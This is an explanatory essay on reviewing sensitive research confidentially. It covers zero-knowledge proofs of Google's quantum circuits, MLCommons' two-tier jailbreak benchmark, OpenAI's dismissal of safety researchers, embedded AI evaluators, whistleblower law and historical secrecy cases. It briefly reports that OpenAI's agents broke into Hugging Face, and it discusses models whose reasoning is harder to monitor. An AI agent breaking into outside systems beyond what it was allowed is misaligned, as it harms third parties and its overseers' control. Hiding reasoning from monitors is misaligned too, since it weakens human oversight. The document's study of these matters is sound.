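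An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone who knew both answers could subtract one from the other to get the secret. The impostor has a 50 percent chance of passing one round and less than one chance in a million of passing 20. The reviewer sees only one answer per round, and each answer alone is a random number, so the exchange doesn't help her find the 6.

Newer tools can produce a proof about an entire program, without any coin tosses by the person checking it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two hidden numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and that the total was 5, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

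### Google's secret quantum circuits

In March 2026 Google used a tool of this kind to announce a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems, with fewer resources. Its researchers wanted people to replace the vulnerable methods in time but did not want to publish instructions for an attack. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that giving an estimate without evidence was also risky, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, which unfounded alarm can damage.

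Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that one version of the attack would need at most 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits (qubits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. They kept secret the circuit, or sequence of operations, for the most demanding step. They published its hash and proved that the circuit used at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and that it gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The attack repeats this step 28 times with some table lookups, for a total of about 81 million gates, which outsiders can check with ordinary arithmetic.

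The researchers could not simply choose easy tests, because the checking program generated the inputs from the circuit itself. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 percent of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

The circuit didn't have to be perfect, because an attack that fails 1 percent of the time is still useful. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the statement revealed two features of their design, but both were already standard. They also noted that their proof system relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof.

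Trail of Bits forged one much sooner, in April, with an ordinary computer. It gave Google's checking program a circuit containing invalid operation codes. The program carried out those operations without counting them, so it certified the circuit as having no Toffoli gates when it had about 6 million. Another bug let the circuit erase qubits in a way that a real quantum computer could not. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. But people who trusted the proof to avoid relying on Google's scientists had still been relying on its programmers. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it.

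The secret lasted about two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) openly described circuits with around 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reported that an open challenge had produced a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Both numbers are below Google's, but the comparison is inexact because teams count differently.

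Gidney, the co-author who originally found Google's improvement, now favours open publication. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explained that his team had already published the main ideas in a paper on another quantum algorithm, where Schrottenloher found them. He also gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail in future: announcing a secret solution attracts many more people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. The first two are Bostrom's attention and idea hazards. This is a single case, and the earlier paper made the secret unusually easy to work out, so it doesn't show how long a better-hidden method would stay secret.

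A zero-knowledge proof would be a poor choice for the training trick. Publishing one would reveal that a large, inexpensive gain exists and who has it. It also would not answer the reviewer's main question, because if test questions had slipped into the training data, the model would still get a high score and the author could produce a valid proof of it.

### Releasing results in two tiers

Reviewers sometimes need to examine evidence that can't all be made public. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced this problem in October 2026 when it released a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) divided the material between the public and authorised reviewers.

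| Material | What everyone can see | What only authorised reviewers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's overall grade and how much less safe it became under attack, plus combined results for each type of harm and attack | Each system's results for each type of harm and attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, finished prompts and code |
| Grading | The rubric, main stages and measured error rates | The models used as graders, their instructions and the exact thresholds |

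Publishing the prompts would have helped people misuse the models. It would also have let developers train their models to resist those particular prompts, which would raise their scores without making the models much safer in general. All eight models were open-weight, so their developers could not fix every copy that people had already downloaded.

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm as well as the typical harm. They don't expect ever to publish individual systems' results for weapons that kill indiscriminately. MLCommons does expect to publish each system's results for child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to this abuse. It withheld them this time because its automated grader still made too many mistakes and the test used only 24 starting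 prompts for each type of harm. A member organisation had suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which MLCommons could not yet calculate properly.

The quality of the outside check depends on who gets access to the restricted material. The only such review Maple and colleagues mentioned was by one of MLCommons's own member organisations, which looked at the attack code. They did not describe a process like IBBIS's for approving other reviewers.

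An independent author with a sensitive finding, such as a new jailbreak, could publish a summary and share the prompts and test records only with approved reviewers. Maple and colleagues recommended timestamped submissions to settle disputes and protect researchers' credit. The author could do the same by publishing a salted hash of the withheld files with the summary. A reviewer who later received the files could then check that the author had not replaced an embarrassing result.

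## Outside reviewers and company secrets

An independent author can decide who sees the training trick. If the same person had found it while working for an AI company, the company would almost certainly own it, and the author could be fired for showing the code to a university scientist without permission.

AI companies' employment contracts usually give the company the rights to employees' inventions and forbid staff to disclose confidential information. An employee who worked out a faster way to train AI models at weekends would probably still not own it. California law lets employees keep inventions they made in their own time with their own equipment, but not inventions related to the employer's business, as this one clearly is.

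An employer's claim also changes what counts as a leak. When an independent author shows the trick to a reviewer, harm follows only if the reviewer passes it on, but an employee breaks the contract just by telling the reviewer, even if the reviewer tells no one. The company has a legal reason to be strict, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

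### Danger to the public and value to the company

Companies withhold information because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable, and often only one of these reasons applies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work: some details could help malicious actors, while others, such as how Anthropic trains models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive.

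| Information | Harm to the public if it spreads | Harm to the company if it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| The prices in a customer's contract | Almost none | Rivals can undercut it |
| A prompt that bypasses safeguards on many companies' models | Criminals can use it | Some embarrassment, but little that a rival could sell |
| A record showing that staff skipped a safety test | None, and the public might benefit from knowing | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
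| The architecture of a more capable model | Rivals may build powerful systems sooner | It loses an expensive lead |

Model architectures are the hardest case because the details an outside reviewer would need to judge a design's safety are much the same as those a rival would need to copy it. A person who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

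Keeping an architecture secret can also serve both safety and profit. When reports appeared in September 2026 that a new OpenAI model revealed less of its reasoning, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried that the reports might start an industry-wide race to build models nobody can monitor. His concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check how much of a company's silence it explains, because a company would stay just as silent for commercial reasons alone.

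### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning.

The outsider in the case was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. That summer he drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reported that Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to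 Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Greenblatt also had an official role. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR took on Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's own chat system and Signal.

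On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

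#### OpenAI's account

In an October 9 note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the fired researchers had described in public. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

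OpenAI did not say publicly what information it thought they had mishandled. It said it preferred to keep employment matters private. This is common and may protect the people concerned, but it leaves outsiders unable to check OpenAI's account.

#### The researchers' account

The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI had given them no written explanation. Korbak wrote that a manager told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

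In an open letter, the researchers denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Greenblatt also denied leaking and said he never gives confidential information to reporters.

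Wang's case also involved an executive's email, which she said OpenAI accused her of accessing repeatedly. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it did not, and she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself but did not explain what it objected to.

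#### What remains in dispute

Nobody disputes that the researchers were in contact with Greenblatt, partly on Signal, or that some of the messages were set to disappear. The main disagreements are over whether they told him anything confidential and whether their warnings influenced the decision to dismiss the researchers. The deleted messages might have settled the first question. Without them, both OpenAI and the researchers have less evidence to support their positions.

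Both sides could also be sincere. Balesni may have had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, while OpenAI thought the permission covered neither Signal nor related technical subjects. Greenblatt's two roles made such a misunderstanding more likely, since a conversation that was part of Korbak's job when Greenblatt was working for METR might have needed separate approval when he was campaigning about model designs. Removing secrets from the proposal was also difficult, because readers of a detailed argument against a design may suspect that someone at the author's company is considering it. Greenblatt, however, had written his own proposal first and was clearly already worried about such designs.

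OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in April 2024. He said he had only shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document. Employees can reasonably conclude that asking outsiders to comment on a draft is risky, even if they think they have removed the secrets. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable whichever account is right.

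### Embedded assessment as the authorised route

In an embedded assessment, a company invites outside evaluators to work inside it, with access close to an employee's. The idea comes from older industries such as banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. METR tried it at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access.

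Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that having evaluators work on site can protect a company's secrets better than sending material out. Evaluators can use the company's computers in a secure room and leave everything there. But they are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task, for example by overhearing a corridor conversation about an unreleased product.

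Companies had no standard terms to copy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had settled what evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. The table compares a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 with the terms each company announced that autumn.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 |
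|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, tests and records, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Devices | OpenAI's, which never left the building | Anthropic's | OpenAI's, on site, for Transluce |
| Escorts and other controls | Both researchers had an escort on site | METR's team keeps its work from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and the employees Apollo can freely talk to |
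| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Anthropic can remove only narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
| Delay | The public summary appeared about ten weeks after the pilot ended | METR needs no approval to publish | OpenAI can ask for time before publication |
| Saying that something was redacted | Not allowed independently | Allowed, and METR can publicly object | Allowed where redactions affect the conclusions |

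#### The summer pilot

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed that they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether a missing detail was unimportant or OpenAI had removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

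METR had better terms for its separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the text. A statement like this reveals no secrets and places almost no burden on the company, yet it lets readers judge how far they can rely on the rest of the report.

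#### Anthropic's terms for METR

Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can complain publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

Anthropic withholds model architectures partly because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company has said it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment depends on them. This is a sensible exception, but Anthropic decides when it applies. The two are most likely to disagree over a new design that worries METR and that Anthropic most wants to protect.

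Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

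#### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The agreements differ in scope. METR, for example, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader scope.

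Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions.

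Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because people can test a released model without working at OpenAI, but not an internal one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the staff under review will see the unpublished results. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee.

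Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term that lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Another term restricts how Apollo can use conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring tool often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of published findings, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have been saying.

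If an employee or anyone else whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

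Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, partly because OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi welcomed the projects but thought they fell well short of employee-like access, and noted that none would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat from the September promise.

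Anthropic's arrangement is more useful to an employee with a worrying finding. Except for the excluded categories of information, the company encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An engineer there could ask METR whether a test result looks like a bug, while an OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list could not ask Apollo the same question without OpenAI knowing.

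### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom than they first offered in negotiations. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised editorial independence days later. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

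Both companies qualified this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. The summer pilot did not follow what OpenAI called its standard practice, which was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions.

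The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but require more experts, who are scarce. An evaluator who has seen several companies can also notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have.

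Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a weakness that an attacker or an AI agent could exploit, for the same reason that security researchers give a software company time to write a patch. The company would need another reason to delay a finding that managers ignored their own rules, because publishing it would not help an attacker.

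Evaluators worry most about depending on the companies they judge. A contract seen by Reuters lets a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. The companies also choose who evaluates them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know that their privileged access has drawbacks. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

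Evaluators may also hold back without an explicit veto. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's comments on their Hugging Face report led them to change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was taken out. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had shaped some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Limits on redaction can't prevent this kind of self-censorship.

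#### Proposals for standard terms

Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing terms in advance and list options for the most contentious ones. A company could keep an assessment secret, announce only that it happened, publish a summary or allow a detailed report. If the company ignores a serious problem, the terms could give evaluators no formal recourse, or allow them to go to a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government agency.

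They favour continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. A company that refused a request for access would have to tell the evaluators why. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government if that didn't resolve them.

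They also suggest ways to protect secrets without making the assessment useless. Evaluators could inspect a random sample of the tasks a company uses to train its models, since these are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. They could also write tests for the company to run on its unfinished models, with only the results returned. Neither method would help much with assessing an architecture, because a sample of a design may not explain how it works.

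These recommendations rest mainly on comparisons with other industries and on a few short trials. Inspectors of banks and nuclear plants usually have a legal right to enter, while AI evaluators have needed an invitation. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, but the developers will still choose the auditors.

### What whistleblower law covers

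Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Such an employee can report information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable chance that an AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of model behavior, such as helping someone make a biological weapon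 or escaping the developer's control.

The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a similarly protected colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer must not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

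An employee who asks a university scientist to check the training trick may meet none of these conditions. The scientist is not on the list of recipients. Like most people who would use confidential review, the employee is still unsure whether there is a danger, and so may not yet have reasonable cause to believe in one. Even a large and worrying gain in capability is not by itself the kind of specific danger the law describes.

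In the OpenAI case, SB 53 would not normally protect a technical discussion with Greenblatt, but it could protect a warning to an executive that met the law's conditions. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The three researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the dismissals, and a court would have to decide that before applying the rule.

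Federal trade secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover a conversation with a friendly researcher.

### What an employee can do before consulting an outsider

An employee who finds the training trick should first seek criticism inside the company. Colleagues on another team can check for bugs and leaked test questions without anyone breaking a contract, and they may know whether the company already uses the trick. They are poor judges of whether the company should use it, since they share the company's interests. The employee has little chance of keeping the trick from the employer, because the contract may require staff to report their inventions. If the employee fears the consequences, the realistic choice is to disclose the result and argue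 for caution at the same time.

If the employee still wants an outside opinion, they should get permission in writing. The dispute over Greenblatt suggests that general encouragement to work with outside safety groups is not enough. The request should name the reviewer, their role, the subject, the exact documents, the means of communication and an end date. For example, the employee could write, "May I ask Dr Lee, as an unpaid reviewer, whether the attached test results could come from a mistake? I would send her only these two pages, use my work account and finish by June 30."

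The company should approve the redacted document itself, not just the idea of sending one, because an employee deciding alone may disagree with the security team about which details are secret. If the company refuses, the employee can ask which details are dangerous and which are commercially valuable. A manager who won't release the code may still let the employee ask a reviewer about the test scores.

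Employees should use the channel the company has approved, even if Signal would better protect the text from outsiders. They also need permission to use disappearing messages. They should keep the written approval, but should not copy confidential files to a personal device to build a record, because doing so may itself break the rules. Anyone who opens something by accident, as Wang said she did, should report it immediately and ask in writing for the access to be removed.

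The outside reviewer should ask to see the permission before reading anything. Someone who knowingly receives a trade secret from an employee with no right to share it may face a legal claim, and can come under suspicion if the secret later appears in the press. The company will probably want the reviewer to sign its nondisclosure agreement. The reviewer should check that the agreement allows them to say in anything they publish that the company removed part of the text.

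If the company refuses, the employee can ask an outsider about published research, though even that may reveal what the company is interested in. An employee worried about serious harm can go to a safety committee, the anonymous internal channel or, if the rules allow, the company's embedded assessors. An employee who thinks the law may protect a report to the government should first speak to their own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

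## The arguments for secrecy and for openness, with two historical cases

Independent researchers have no employer to decide what they may show to outsiders, and they disagree about whether safety research should normally be public. Tamsin Leake, who wanted a forum where authors could choose their readers, urged people to stop publishing it. Beren Millidge thought the field already kept far too much secret. Neither had much evidence beyond personal experience, but governments and scientists had faced similar choices over cryptography in the 1970s and bird flu in 2011, and both times they tried a form of confidential review.

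### Leake's case for secrecy

In a forum essay, Leake asked alignment researchers to share ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust. She knew of no infrastructure for sharing ideas this way and advised people to keep theirs to themselves in the meantime. She thought very little research helps only alignment, because a method that makes AI more understandable or more helpful is useful to everyone who builds AI. She wanted researchers to ask whether publishing an idea would help alignment more than capabilities.

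She expected capabilities researchers to get more out of most published ideas than alignment researchers would, because there are far more of them and they have far more money.

A commenter turned the numbers against her. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only 10 percent, whereas a ban on publishing might slow safety research by half. Leake wanted safety research to finish first, so what matters is which kind of research slows down by the larger proportion. Let k be what one safety researcher's publications add to capabilities, measured so that a full-time capabilities researcher adds 1. Silence then slows capabilities by

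k / (10 + k)

For this to reach one half, k would have to be 10, meaning that the side effects of safety work would have to advance capabilities ten times as much as work aimed directly at them. Even if silence slowed safety research by only 10 percent, k would have to be about 1.1 for capabilities to slow equally.

Another reader replied that safety work can advance capabilities disproportionately, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback. The commenter doubted that example, as others in the field have. But the reader was right that the calculation describes average work and is of little use for judging exceptions. The training trick, if it is real, would be worth far more to an AI company than most papers. An author can therefore reject Leake's advice for ordinary research and still follow it for the trick.

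Leake also assumed that capabilities researchers use what safety researchers publish. She expected OpenAI, for example, to use any new insight into how models work to build dangerous systems sooner. Several commenters thought she overestimated how much attention published work gets. One pointed out that researchers at AI companies are busy with their own plans and ignore most new ideas unless there is strong experimental evidence or someone they respect vouches for them. The commenter reasoned that there are too many ideas to try, so the valuable thing is knowing which ones work.

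A longer reply noted that many brilliant ideas in machine learning have turned out to be useless, and that most capabilities work consists of experiments to find out which ideas work. Its author could think of very few capabilities insights, if any, that had come from alignment research, and suggested that if Leake knew of some too dangerous to name, a trusted third party might check them without revealing the details. The reply made an exception for anyone who finds an inexpensive way to improve training and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, saying that person should think again before publishing. The training trick fits this description closely.

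Finally, Leake addressed releases that seem too small or too late to matter. She argued that small harms add up, and that drawing attention to an idea does damage even if the idea is already public. Her analogy was roughly that if a ship is 85 percent of the way out of the harbour, nobody should push it to 87. This argument relies on publication being irreversible, which is hard to dispute.

But time lost by not publishing is just as hard to recover. One commenter argued that delaying powerful AI is worthwhile only if people do something useful with the delay, and that much less useful research would happen if everyone worried about catastrophe stopped publishing. It would also become harder to win over academics, whose support had helped get governments to act. The fact that publication can't be undone is a good reason to hold back a particular finding while somebody checks it, but not to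 hold back a whole field's work indefinitely.

Leake later explained that she mainly wanted people to think before publishing, because many published by default. She also thought research on what goals to give an AI was generally safer to publish than research on how to make the AI pursue them. The long reply recommended that researchers form small, high-trust groups, discuss their work there, and perhaps release it in stages. The two writers still disagreed about how much should stay private, but both wanted researchers to have somewhere private to discuss their work first.

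### Millidge's case for openness

Beren Millidge based his four conditions for secrecy on a longer argument about how secrecy affects the people who practise it. He began by arguing that secrecy prevents criticism. Nobody else can correct an idea they haven't seen, and its author often can't correct it either. Hearing about a machine learning idea rarely shows whether it works, so somebody has to run experiments. These are slow and fiddly, and people who think an idea is dangerous are reluctant to test it.

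In the forum discussion of his essay, Steven Byrnes agreed that people get little feedback on these judgements and can be bad at them for a long time without noticing. This is also true of people who publish too much, since a researcher whose paper helped a company build a more powerful model will probably never hear about it.

Millidge also thought that secrecy leads authors to overrate their ideas. Checking whether an idea is new can take days of reading, which seems a waste of time to people who have already decided not to pursue it. They go on believing that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with. Millidge compared them to a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start one.

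One participant in the discussion offered a possible counterexample. They had heard that staff at Conjecture thought of chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step) and decided it was too hazardous to share. The technique did prove powerful, but other researchers published it soon afterwards, and the participant thought it would have been obvious to any schoolteacher. If this second-hand story is true, the staff overestimated how much their silence could achieve.

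Millidge also argued that claiming to hold a dangerous secret brings status, because the person appears both brilliant and responsible and nobody can show that the secret is worthless. He compared this to a market in which people can bet that a price will rise but not that it will fall, so prices end up too high. A participant replied that most people who worry about hazardous ideas see themselves as ordinary researchers who might stumble on something important. That may well be true of their motives, but others still have no way to check their claims. A confidential reviewer can check them, provided the agreement lets the reviewer say afterwards that the finding was a mistake.

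Millidge did not think a group of trusted insiders would solve the problem. He expected requests to overwhelm them, and the experts consulted about a private research hub were unwilling to run one. He also doubted that the people a field trusts at the beginning will produce most of its later insights. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and could not have made them if a few elite professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Similarly, most of the people who have advanced machine learning since 2012 were not yet experts then.

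The main reply was that one person or a small group can sometimes find a central idea, though applying it may take a whole field. The participants' best example was Claude Shannon's information theory. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of message need different kinds of equipment. Shannon showed that every channel has a capacity, measured in bits, and that a message of any kind can get through almost without error if it contains less information than the channel can carry.

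Telegraph operators had struggled with noisy lines for decades without discovering this. A sceptic answered that they had not needed to, because a person who receives "SLRINGTIME" can guess the right word. The sceptic thought that only encrypted messages and digital computers made a mathematical solution necessary, and that others would soon have found one without Shannon. Shannon's defenders contrasted his work with the transistor, which several groups had been working towards when his laboratory invented it. They added that a colleague who shared his office produced the first really efficient error-correcting code within a few years.

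Shannon's case is evidence that a small circle can make a great discovery, and perhaps that private conversation is enough for its first application. He published the discovery, however, so his case is poor evidence for keeping such discoveries private. MIRI's years of closed research produced little, but that doesn't settle whether discoveries should be kept private either.

Finally, Millidge warned that people can abuse secrecy. A leader can claim that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to reveal, which makes the decision impossible to challenge. Managers can use the same excuse to stop staff from telling each other about bad treatment, or to threaten a whistleblower. Participants in the discussion had little to say in reply, and a leader who is the only judge of what must stay secret is hard to defend. The best protection is to have an outsider confirm that the hazard exists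 and to set a date when the restriction ends. A confidential review can include both.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams funded by NIH, the US government's medical research agency, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could travel through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his team's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of government and outside experts, to review both papers privately.

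*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members voted for redaction in December 2011. The journals would publish the general conclusions, while scientists and health officials who needed the methods would receive them separately. NIH (2011) announced that the government was working on a secure way to share the methods. The recommendation was not binding, but the authors reluctantly accepted it. The editors of *Science* agreed on the condition that there be a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

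#### Why nobody built the access scheme

Export controls made it difficult to share the research with only some people. These controls restrict the transfer abroad of technology and information that could be used for weapons. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explained that they normally exempt basic research, but only if researchers share it freely. Once Kawaoka and Fouchier agreed to limit access, they could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues overseas. When the board met again in March 2012, the organisers needed special licences from the US and Dutch governments so that foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies afterwards.

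Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency would run the scheme. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, where to store the material, and what to do if an approved scientist passed it on. Approved scientists would also have needed to publish later work that built on the secret details, and those papers could have revealed them.

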